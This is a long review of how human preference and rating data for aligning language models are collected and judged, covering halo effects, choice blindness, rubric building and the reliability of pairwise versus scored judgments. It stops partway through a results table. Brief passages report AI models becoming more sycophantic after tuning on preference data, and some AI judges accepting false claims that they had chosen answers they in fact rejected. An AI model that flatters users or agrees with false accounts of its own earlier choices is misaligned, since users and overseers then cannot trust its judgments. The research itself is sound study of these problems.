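PRISM rarely shows how two people perceive the same answer. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings that do, to train models on the views of different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers that a model without safety filtering gave to prompts about gender. Participants first read definitions of five attributes. They then said, on a five-step scale, how far they agreed that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, and stereotypically biased.

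On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. Ali and colleagues treat this as evidence that conflicting preferences are fundamental to such judgments. The figure alone doesn't show this, because even a one-step difference counts as disagreement. Suppose three raters hold the same opinion, but each picks the matching step half the time, the step above a quarter of the time and the step below a quarter of the time. All three would give the same rating about 16% of the time (0.5³ + 2 × 0.25³), so their ratings would differ on about 84% of answers.

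The differences between groups are better evidence of real disagreement:

| Attribute | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | 18% lower among men than women |
| Stereotypical bias | 20.9% lower among men than women |
| Sensitivity and openness | 27.9% higher among conservatives than liberals, 58% higher among Black than White participants |
| Emotional awareness | 27% higher among conservatives than liberals, 44% higher among Black than White participants |
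| Helpfulness | 40.6% lower among people aged 51 to 60 than among those aged 18 to 30 |

(These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating and not a distance on the five-step scale.)

Gender predicted ratings of toxicity and bias but not of emotional awareness, while politics and ethnicity predicted ratings of emotional awareness but not of toxicity or bias. An overall score would have obscured these differences. The separate ratings also make scale use a less convincing explanation for the disagreement. If Black participants agreed more readily with every statement, they should also have rated the answers as more toxic and more helpful, but the analysis found no clear sign of either.

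People within the same group often disagreed about toxicity. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, so knowing someone's group is little help in predicting how that person will rate a particular answer.

The survey did not ask how much each attribute mattered, so it provides the ratings in the weighted sum but not the weights. A toxicity rating may also reflect values as well as perception. A man and a woman may notice the same insult but rate its toxicity differently because they disagree about how bad it is. Perception and values are much easier to separate for plain qualities such as length than for toxicity or sensitivity, which people have to apply their values to rate at all.

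### When one impression colours every rating

Of the answers that participants rated emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% toxic and 33.5% stereotypically biased. Ali and colleagues conclude that people can see good and bad qualities in the same answer. For example, one answer wished a series of gruesome deaths on a man who had killed a little girl. A rater might well find it emotionally aware, because it responds to the horror of the crime, and also toxic. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain the overlap, because the researchers screened out participants who gave the same rating on all five attributes.

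However, the meaning of 20.8% depends on how often people called any answer toxic. If they called 21% of all answers toxic, the two ratings were unrelated, but if they called 40% toxic, an answer that seemed emotionally aware was about half as likely as an average one to be called toxic. This could be because emotionally aware answers really are less toxic, or because people who liked an answer rated it favourably on everything.

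The second possibility is the halo effect, in which an overall impression colours ratings of separate qualities. It can make a difference in weights look like a difference in perception. Suppose Ana dislikes the long answer about back pain only because of its length, but her poor impression leads her to rate its factuality at 50 instead of 80. Her overall score is still 48. The formula now gives (48 − 40)/(50 − 40) = 0.8, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that Ana cares about factuality as much as Ben does and that she doubts the facts.

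Ratings of separate qualities usually rise and fall together. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), people rated 776 conversations with seven AI models. Their overall satisfaction correlated at 0.63 to 0.78 with their ratings of four narrower qualities, such as naturalness and effectiveness. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) reports strong correlations between people's overall ratings of images and nearly every attribute, whereas the model GPT-4o rated the attributes almost independently of each other. But good answers also tend to be good in several ways, so a high correlation does not prove a halo effect. Replacing people with AI raters would not necessarily prevent one. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), AI ratings of a business model shifted by 12 to 13 percentage points when the prompt named a famous backer.

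A better test changes one quality and checks whether ratings of another change. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, did this by accident while checking whether crowdworkers were paying attention. The workers marked answers for ten types of error. Some answers were irrelevant because the same model had written them for a different prompt, but they should have been no more likely than usual to contain false statements or contradict themselves. Workers were told to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still reported more factual errors and contradictions in the irrelevant answers. They did not report more repetition or refusals, which are easier to check. This suggests that a bad impression affects ratings most when errors are hard to check.

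Participants in PRISM distinguished between attributes, so their ratings are not all halo effect. When Chen and colleagues used all seven performance ratings to predict a reason, the rating for the matching attribute had an association of 0.20 to 0.58, while the others averaged 0.00 to 0.07. But participants answered the two sets of questions together, and the questions were worded almost identically, so some of the match may come from a wish to be consistent. Among the 21 models, those with high average ratings on one attribute usually had high averages on the rest, with a mean correlation of 0.92. After the researchers removed this general quality, people's priorities still predicted which models they favoured, but the effect fell from 0.93 points to 0.29.

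### Confident answers seem more accurate

Hosking and colleagues also ran an experiment on tone. They gave models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative, and had separate groups of crowdworkers judge the answers' overall quality, errors and assertiveness. Because tone might affect how many errors the answers actually contained, the three researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error.

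The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their checks are an imperfect standard, but a bias in their marking would have to be large to produce these opposite trends.

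This result means that an attribute can appear to have a low weight because people misjudge it, even if they care about it. Hosking and colleagues used the error marks to predict the overall scores that other workers had given. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Yet PRISM's participants placed factuality near the top of their priorities. The workers may also have given factuality a high weight in the weighted sum, but they could not penalize errors they did not notice.

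Later work found a similar pattern with length. Chen and colleagues report that participants rated longer answers as more factual and informative, even after allowing for 11 other features of the text. This is weaker evidence of bias than the experiment on tone, because nobody varied length independently and longer answers often do contain more information. The ratings are also harder to interpret because PRISM puts "factual and informative" into one statement, so a long answer with a false claim could deserve a high rating for being informative and a low one for being factual. Such errors can also spread to models. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models tuned on PRISM's preferences became wordier and more sycophantic.

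### Qualities that nobody listed

PRISM's seven attributes do not include length, so Ana would have had nowhere to record that she chose the religious answer because it was shorter. She might have marked it as well-written or helpful, and a researcher would have read her choice as a judgment of quality.

Length mattered more than any other feature that Chen and colleagues measured. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, even though the models were told to keep their answers short. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.9 points higher, and refusals or reminders that the writer was an AI with scores 2.1 points lower. Together, the five features that PRISM's list omitted explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the seven text features meant to represent the listed attributes. That comparison somewhat favours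 the omitted features, because counting words is easier than measuring creativity.

Participants also noticed gaps in the list. In the opening survey, 332 of them used a box for other qualities. Some asked for brief answers, current information or an admission when the model did not know something. Some wanted the model to sound human, while others wanted it to stop pretending to be human. PRISM's seven attributes can't show this disagreement, but adding "sounds human" to the list would have revealed it.

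A longer list of attributes would capture more of these differences, but no list is complete. In a survey of 51 mostly technical users by Itzhak and colleagues, 41% said they judged a model partly by how well it fitted their way of working, a criterion that means something different for each user. OpenAI's CoVal instead lets participants write their own criteria.

### The missing ratings of rejected answers

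PRISM has no attribute ratings for the rejected answers, so researchers cannot calculate directly why the chosen answer won. Chen and colleagues had to use text features and other people's opinions of the models instead. The ratings also cluster near the top of the scale, because people had already picked an answer they liked. This selection can also hide a halo effect, because an answer that is weak on one quality usually has to be strong on another to win.

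Timing is also a problem, because participants had read at least two more answers from the same model before they rated the first. A conversation that went badly could lower their opinion of a first answer they had initially liked.

Rating all four opening answers on performance would take 28 sliders per conversation instead of seven. Adding only the answer that the participant scored lowest would bring the total to 14 and would show how far apart the participant thought the best and worst answers were on each attribute.

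## What do written reasons add, and do they report the real causes of a choice?

In a text box, Ana could have explained in a few words that she chose the religious answer because it was short. Unlike a slider, free text can also express a condition ("I'd welcome the mention of God if I had brought up my faith") or describe an answer that nobody offered.

Two participants in an OpenAI study gave identical rankings to four answers about whether people should stop eating beef. Both put a balanced answer first and tied two one-sided answers for last. One objected that the one-sided answers imposed an opinion. The other also disliked the way the AI wrote "us" and "our", as if it were human. The rankings don't show this difference, and few designers would think to include a slider for rating pronoun use.

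Written reasons can also show that people understood a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Asking each annotator the same question again would not reveal the difference, because each could answer consistently, but their written reasons might.

### A reason for each choice, or a comment at the end

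Each written reason in Community Alignment is tied to a single choice and can be quite specific. One annotator liked an answer for its "measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". Zhang and colleagues expect such reasons to be easier to use in training. In the enlarged dataset, 44% of the comparisons have one.

PRISM's participants commented after the conversation ended. One complained that "it was missing asking me questions, a conversation is a back and forth". This concerns the model's behaviour over several turns, and the participant might never have mentioned it when explaining a single choice, especially if none of the answers on the screen asked a question. But the comment doesn't show which answers the participant scored lower for this reason.

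When people explain a single choice, they tend to describe the answer they picked, so praise for answer D may not show whether they found answer A nearly as good or strongly disliked it.

### Turning reasons into rules for a model

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, most of them written to represent different opinions, and explained their ranking. They also scored some prewritten criteria for a good answer and could add their own. Participants had to read English but could write their explanations in their native language.

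OpenAI wanted to know whether people agreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked a set of answers, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

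The rankings showed where people disagreed with the Spec, and the written reasons helped OpenAI decide what to change. In one method, a researcher read the feedback and proposed a change to the Spec. An AI model then judged whether each written reason supported the change, contradicted it or didn't address it. In the other method, an AI model read the rankings and reasons, proposed changes, and kept those that brought rankings based on the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. The researcher caught some things the automated method missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

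Neither method can confirm that participants wanted the change. Someone's reason for preferring one answer to one prompt may not extend to other prompts, and OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected others on grounds of principle or practicality. OpenAI also used the reasons mainly to find preferences that participants shared, and left the disagreements for later research.

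### How CoVal turns criteria into a rubric

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the criteria from the same study to build a rubric for each prompt. Unlike a reason, a criterion describes what any answer to the prompt should do. Ana's reason was that A is shorter, and her criterion might be "keep it brief".

After ranking the four answers, participants rated each of six prewritten criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that an answer should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and a rating further from zero meant that the participant cared more. Anyone who wrote a new criterion rated it too, but no other participant saw it.

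AI classifiers then removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as an instruction to be neutral and also take a side. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, with an average of 15.4 criteria from 16.7 people per prompt. CoVal-full keeps all of these criteria. For the shorter CoVal-core, an AI model with some human review merged duplicates and kept up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that did not conflict with each other.

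To score an answer with the full version, Hitzig and colleagues add up the contributions of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest achievable total. Each criterion contributes

mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The invented criteria below show how this treats disagreement.

| Criterion | Ratings | Mean | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten and fairly popular | 16 people, averaging 6 | 6 | 12 |
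| Written by one participant | one rating of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Prewritten and divisive | eight ratings of 10 and eight of −10 | 0 | 0 |

One enthusiastic author counts for almost as much as sixteen moderately interested people. A criterion that splits participants evenly gets no weight, like one that nobody cares about. The score is the same in both cases, but researchers can still tell them apart because the individual ratings remain in the dataset.

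### Disagreement inside a rubric

The criteria show much more about disagreement than the scores do. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to avoid moral or religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or point out the power that men hold over women. They disagreed more about which subjects belong in the answer than about whether polygyny is good, which a ranking of four answers would hardly have revealed.

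In another prompt, a manager who thought women too emotional to lead asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. One criterion called for a clear moral objection and another for a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds. Both have a positive mean rating. If each criterion came from one participant and nobody else rated it, the ratings are less contradictory than they look, but the data can't show how many people were on each side. CoVal-core, the short version, contains neither criterion for this prompt, so its readers would not know that the conflict existed.

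Rubrics can also help explain why one answer scored higher than another. In one example, a parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking met all four core criteria, while GPT-5-Chat met two. GPT-5-Chat did not encourage the parent to express unconditional love, and it did not supply conversation starters with a short script. Someone who considers the criterion about unconditional love culturally loaded can remove it and recalculate. GPT-5-Thinking would still lead, meeting all three remaining criteria to GPT-5-Chat's two.

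### How well do the rubrics predict rankings?

To test the rubrics, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before. For 140 of the prompts, participants ranked three answers: the favourite from the original study, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

When two answers had different rubric scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Results were similar for new and returning participants. The rubrics predicted the participants' average ranking better, with the full version ordering 75% of pairs correctly and the core version 76%. Averaging smooths out individual tastes, so a rubric that averages many people's ratings should predict an average ranking more easily than one person's choice.

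The rubrics did worse on the original four answers. The full version matched the average order of only 61% of pairs, and the core version matched 58%. This is surprising because the same people had supplied both the criteria and the rankings, and the answers differed more in score. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two studies are hard to compare because the sets of answers were so different. A plausible explanation is that the original answers took opposing views, while the later three were all versions of one popular answer. If so, the rubrics are better at predicting which improvements most people will like than how people divide over values.

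### Sorting reasons into categories

Researchers have to sort written reasons into categories before counting them. They usually read a sample, draft a list of categories with definitions, and have several people independently apply it to new examples. If these coders often disagree, the categories are too vague or the examples too ambiguous.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure to disputed pairs of answers rather than to written reasons. The pairs came from MultiPref and from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people score each answer for helpfulness. Excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, people disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The researchers used 100 disputed pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of ten possible causes of disagreement.

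| Possible cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
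| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

(A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.)

Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Kappa for their agreement on the full set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. That is reasonable for this kind of judgment, but careful readers still often named different causes for the same dispute.

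Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their taxonomy can't establish this, because it has no category for an annotator who misread an answer or clicked carelessly, and the "errors" in the table are the AI's. Two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length or formatting, so a coder could find a plausible cause for a split even if four people had voted at random. Coding some pairs on which the annotators agreed would have shown how often these differences appear without causing a dispute. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) proposes a broader taxonomy that divides causes into the material, the task and the annotator, and includes annotators' errors in the last group.

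Asking annotators for their reasons at least lets them say what they noticed. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens. Thirteen of them later wrote 1,378 reasons for their choices, covering the 106 pairs that had split the group 10–10 or 11–9. The researchers cut the reasons into sentences and used software to group similar ones, and an AI model named and merged the groups. They also built a dictionary of recurring terms to count how often each person mentioned four considerations: images, colour theme, readability versus visual polish, and simplicity versus completeness.

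For each consideration, a person's position is

(n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + 2)

where n₁ and n₂ count the reasons on either side. Someone who mentions readability eight times and polish twice gets (8 − 2)/12 = 0.5. Someone who mentions readability once and polish never gets only 0.33, because the 2 in the formula pulls positions towards zero when there is little evidence.

The written reasons separated two causes of disagreement that look the same in votes. Some people cared about the same thing but wanted opposite versions of it, such as light or dark colours, while others paid attention to different things. When the researchers split the prompts in half at random and compared each person's positions in the two halves, the typical correlation was 0.92 for readability against polish and 0.84 for simplicity against completeness. It was 0.68 for images and 0.53 for colour, though fewer people mentioned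 these often enough to compare.

This is far more stable than Chen and colleagues' estimates of priorities from PRISM scores, though each person here supplied much more evidence. But people can give the same reason consistently even if it isn't what drives their choices. A person who always writes about readability may care about it most, or may find it easy to write about.

### Inferring reasons from choices

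Another approach ignores people's stated reasons and looks for patterns in their choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies it to seven preference datasets. The researchers convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. An AI model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers discard descriptions that fail a test on new pairs.

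Finally, they estimate how each feature affects the probability that people choose answer A:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, and β is positive if people tend to favour the feature and negative if they tend to reject it. Including length prevents a feature from getting credit just because it is common in longer answers. Together, the features improve on guessing by about two thirds as much as a full reward model does.

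The method can find disagreement between annotators when a dataset has many choices from each person, as Community Alignment does. Movva and colleagues let β differ between annotators and found that people varied most over whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Formatting was also one of the more common causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, which used a quite different method.

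Written reasons can help explain a pattern in annotators' choices. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. When the researchers read examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt, which an annotator could have said in one sentence. From the choices alone, a developer might conclude that the annotators didn't care about the environment, even though 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

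PRISM participants tended to reject answers in which the model declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14 points), but also answers that asserted definite opinions (−8 points). Movva and colleagues infer that people want the model to engage with the subject in a balanced way. The average effects would also fit another explanation, that some participants disliked evasion and others disliked being told what to think.

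An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), prompts an AI model to compress a set of choices into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues report that their method finds over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. Neither method proves that a feature caused anyone's choice, because the feature may only accompany something else that people liked.

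Some annotators in Community Alignment had explained their choices, so Movva and colleagues could compare the two approaches. For 5,000 pairs, they used an AI judge to check whether the annotator's explanation matched any of the roughly four features active for that pair. The judge found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

The gap is good evidence that people write about real differences between the answers, but weaker evidence that they report why they chose. An active feature only marks a difference between two texts, whether or not that difference affected the choice. Suppose answer A is shorter and more religious than answer B. If Ana writes that she chose A because it was shorter, her reason would count as a match even if the religious content was why she chose it.

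### Reasons for choices that nobody made

Doubts about whether people know their own reasons are much older than AI, as Wu recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but they talked about differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

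In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly swapped the pictures, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. Otherwise they defended a choice they had not made, often confidently and in detail. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In a later study of moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

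Wu adapted the experiment to AI preference data. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. After some choices, Wu showed them the selected answer alone on a new page and asked them to justify choosing it. Four times per person, Wu instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that labeled it as the selected one. Participants pointed out 18 of these 200 swaps (9%).

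| What the written reason contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the selected answer | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the answer the person had really selected | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Only general praise or comment, such as "Good response" | 71 | 35.5% |

One prompt was about why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant selected an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The next page displayed the rejected answer instead, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate" and cited its claim about brightness. Reasons like this were no different from genuine ones in length or writing time, so a developer could not use either measure to filter them out.

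The sample is small, and the 200 swaps are not independent tests because each person had four. Eleven people made all 18 detections, and the other 39 pointed out none of their swaps. Allowing for this, the margin of error on the 9% is about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with about 4 if every swap had involved a different person. The true rate could therefore be 3% or 15%, but it is very unlikely to be 50%.

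A more serious uncertainty is whether the people who didn't object had failed to notice the swaps. Nine people who raised no objection during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed and kept quiet. Others may have written their reasons from memory without reading the page. AI models sorted the reasons into categories, with manual checks, and a second review reclassified 13. Wu acknowledges that professional annotators may behave differently and that their software often keeps both answers on the screen, which would make a swap much easier to see.

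### What the swaps imply about sincere reasons

The experiment shows that people can give a specific and apparently sincere reason that cannot have caused their choice, because it describes the answer they rejected. A convincing reason is therefore not necessarily accurate. However, only 21% of the reasons drew on the swapped answer, and among the 111 reasons that raised no objection and had enough detail to trace, 62% fitted the answer the person had actually chosen. The experiment therefore does not show that 91% of written reasons are invented.

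The experiment also provides little evidence of how often people are wrong about their reasons when nobody deceives them. People may well be right when they work out afterwards why they liked the answer they did choose. The participants' preferences were also probably weak, since they agreed with the dataset's existing choices only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close to a toss-up. Chandra, who felt that answer A imposed religion, would be more likely than they were to object if the page presented A as Chandra's choice. The higher detection rates for moral attitudes fit this, although people in that study still missed at least half of the swaps.

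Wu argues that choice blindness threatens the data used to train AI. The threat to data containing only choices is less direct than the detection rate suggests, because each person chose before the swap, and an ordinary dataset would have recorded that original choice. The danger is greater for datasets that rely on people's reasons or ask them to confirm or revise an earlier answer.

A better test of a reason is to change the feature it names and see whether the choice changes. If Ana says she chose A because it was shorter, researchers can shorten B, lengthen A and ask her to choose again. Hosking and colleagues' experiment on tone suggests that this is worth doing because someone might sincerely praise an answer for its accuracy when its confident tone created that impression.

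Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu told 15 AI models, without any pressure, that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. But the models could reread their earlier justifications. When Wu had them first give only a choice, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1. Those four seem to have used their earlier reasons mainly as a written record to check against.

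### Does explaining a choice change it?

Asking for reasons can also alter the preference. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of expert tasters. Students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second experiment, students chose college courses, and evaluating every attribute of every course had a similar effect to analyzing reasons, so rating attributes may also alter preferences. In 1993, Wilson and colleagues found that students who thought about their reasons chose a different type of poster to take home than students who did not, and were less satisfied with it three weeks later.

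One explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words. Warmth or a good rhythm may be harder to describe than brevity or factual detail. If this carries over to AI answers, requiring reasons would shift choices towards answers with qualities that are easy to defend. These were small studies of students, though, and agreement with experts is a questionable standard for a matter of taste. The more relevant finding for a preference dataset is that people who considered their reasons chose differently.

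In the study of phone screens by Peng and colleagues, participants saw their earlier choice, explained it and could revise it. They left 92.7% of the 1,378 choices unchanged. This seems reassuring, because all the pairs had divided the group almost evenly and one might have expected people to change more of their choices.

However, seeing the earlier choice gave people something to defend, and Wu's participants readily defended choices they hadn't made. Peng and colleagues had no comparison group that reconsidered its choices without explaining them, so the 7.3% could reflect explanation, second thoughts or ordinary inconsistency. The result also doesn't show what would have happened if participants had written their reasons before choosing the first time.

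Community Alignment and OpenAI's study record each choice before its explanation, so writing the explanation can't change that choice. Having to explain may still affect later choices, because people soon learn to expect it. Community Alignment contains choices with and without reasons, so researchers could compare the two to look for this effect, provided that the annotators didn't decide which choices to explain.

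### Whose reasons get written down?

Asking for written reasons favours people who write easily, and Community Alignment's English-only rule for explanations favoured those who write easily in English. Auditors rated samples of the explanations as high, medium or low in quality, and the project removed annotators who repeatedly wrote poor ones. This is a sensible defence against careless work, but it can also exclude the preferences of careful annotators who write poorly, and so bias the choices as well as the explanations.

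OpenAI let people write in their own language, which helps, but CoVal still depends on who was willing to write. If everyone who saw a prompt rated the same six prewritten criteria, participants contributed about nine of the 15.4 criteria in the average rubric, or roughly one for every two people. Those who wrote nothing could still rate the prewritten criteria, but Hitzig and colleagues admit that these may steer people's thinking and miss what matters to them.

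Automated checks can catch some poor explanations. For *PrivacyAlign*, an AI auditor scored each explanation from 1 to 5, worked out which answer it argued for, and checked whether its factual claims matched the texts. These checks would expose an annotator who chose A but praised a feature found only in B, though they can't show that a feature of A was the reason the annotator chose A.

Audits of written reasons are also a weak defence against explanations written by AI. A chatbot that sees both answers and the annotator's choice can easily write the detailed, accurate and consistent justification that auditors reward. If many annotators used chatbots this way, their reasons would start to sound alike, and researchers might mistake the chatbot's habits for values that people share. Community Alignment removed annotators suspected of using AI, and Wu disabled copying and pasting, but neither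 measure stops someone from retyping a chatbot's reply. *PrivacyAlign* showed annotators an AI-written comparison of the two answers, but only after they had submitted their own labels, choice and explanation. The comparison therefore couldn't influence their first explanation, although they may have consulted another chatbot before writing it.

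## Which format gives the more reliable judgments, and at what cost?

Human judgments cost money by the hour, so a slower format needs a benefit that justifies the extra expense. Written reasons can provide one by adding information. Rating scales and pairwise choice are closer substitutes, because a developer can use either to find out which answer people prefer. People who favour one usually argue that it is more reliable.

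Reliability can mean that different people agree with each other, that one person gives the same judgment when asked again, or that the judgments recover an order of quality the researchers already know. Raters who always picked the longer answer would meet the first two standards perfectly, but their judgments wouldn't show which answer was better. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of a UCLA team that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The team focused so much on agreement between its coders that it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

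### Why percentages of agreement mislead

Two people who flip coins to choose between two answers agree half the time. In a best-of-four choice, the format used by Ziegler and colleagues (2019) in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, random picks match only 25% of the time. On a seven-point scale, random scores spread evenly over the scale match about 14% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

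kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement of 60% gives a kappa of 0.20 with two options, 0.47 with four and 0.53 with seven. So 60% agreement is poor for a pairwise choice but respectable for a best-of-four choice.

Chance agreement also rises when people use one option much more than the others. Two raters who each call a random 80% of answers acceptable will agree 68% of the time on average (0.8² + 0.2²). Kraus and Kroll recommend measures that correct for chance agreement over percentages. They recommend Krippendorff's alpha when each person judges only some of the items, as in most preference datasets.

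Even a corrected agreement figure depends on which answers people judge, because they agree easily when one answer is excellent and the other is nonsense. A fair test would have the same people judge the same answers in both formats, and few studies do this.

### Thurstone's argument and the evidence from exams

The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people judge more consistently when they compare two things than when they judge one alone. In his model, each look at an item produces an impression equal to the item's true value plus a random error, and people pick the item that makes the stronger impression. The chance that people pick item A over item B depends on the gap between their true values and on the size of the errors, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. Differences in harshness between judges cancel out, because a judge who marks every item down by ten points still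 makes the same choices.

Education researchers call this idea comparative judgment. Examiners pick the better essay in each of many pairs, and software turns their choices into a scale. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 such datasets from several disciplines. They concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough, and advised researchers to aim for a reliability of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

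These figures describe the reliability of a pooled scale, not of any one judge. A common check is to split the judges at random into two groups, build a scale from each group's choices, and see how well the two scales match. The scales can match closely even when individual judges often disagree. If 60% of people prefer a secular answer and 40% a religious one, two random groups of 200 will nearly always both rank the secular answer first, even though two people picked at random would prefer different answers 48% of the time.

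Individual examiners do not seem to judge much more reliably when they compare essays than when they mark them. In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, a report for the exam regulator Ofqual, Holmes, Black and Morin (2017) had teams of 12 to 15 examiners judge 60 history essays for each of three questions. When examiners ranked the essays, their orders correlated with the principal examiner's at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.57 for a parallel group that gave ordinary marks. Pairwise choices produced a scale with a reliability of nearly 0.9, but that scale pooled the whole team's judgments, with 23 to 27 for each essay.

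Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tried to find out where such high figures come from. According to Holmes and colleagues, Benton and Gallacher took marks that 17 people had given to a set of English essays and turned them into artificial comparisons, in which the essay with the higher mark won. The artificial comparisons predicted pupils' results on related tests at least as well as real ones did. Benton and Gallacher concluded that comparative judgment is "multiple marking combined with a simple mark scheme and fancy statistics", meaning that most of its advantage comes from asking many people.

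Collecting many judgments takes a lot of time. In their study, a comparison took about 3.5 minutes and marking an essay took 7. But each essay appeared in nearly 14 comparisons, so even with each comparison's time split between two essays, the total was 23.5 minutes per essay. Two ordinary markers needed 14 minutes and predicted the other results equally well. *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?*, from the exam board AQA, reaches a similar conclusion for national exams. It estimates that 20 judgments for each script would take 1.25 million hours. That implies about a million scripts, which examiners could mark once in 250,000 hours at AQA's assumed rate of four an hour.

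### Fifty-one lawyers and three levels of quality

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test with AI answers. The researchers took 30 legal tasks, such as finding weaknesses in a motion or drafting a checklist for a share purchase, from a collection compiled by the legal AI company Harvey. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. These instructions set an intended order of quality that did not depend on either of the formats being tested. The researchers kept the levels close together so that the comparisons would not be trivial. Another model, GPT-5.4, preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 trials.

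The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience, who alternated between formats. On one task, a lawyer compared three answers, one from each level, in all three pairs. On the next, the lawyer scored three answers against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. The lawyers made 1,530 choices and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

| | Pairwise choice | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
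| Single judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
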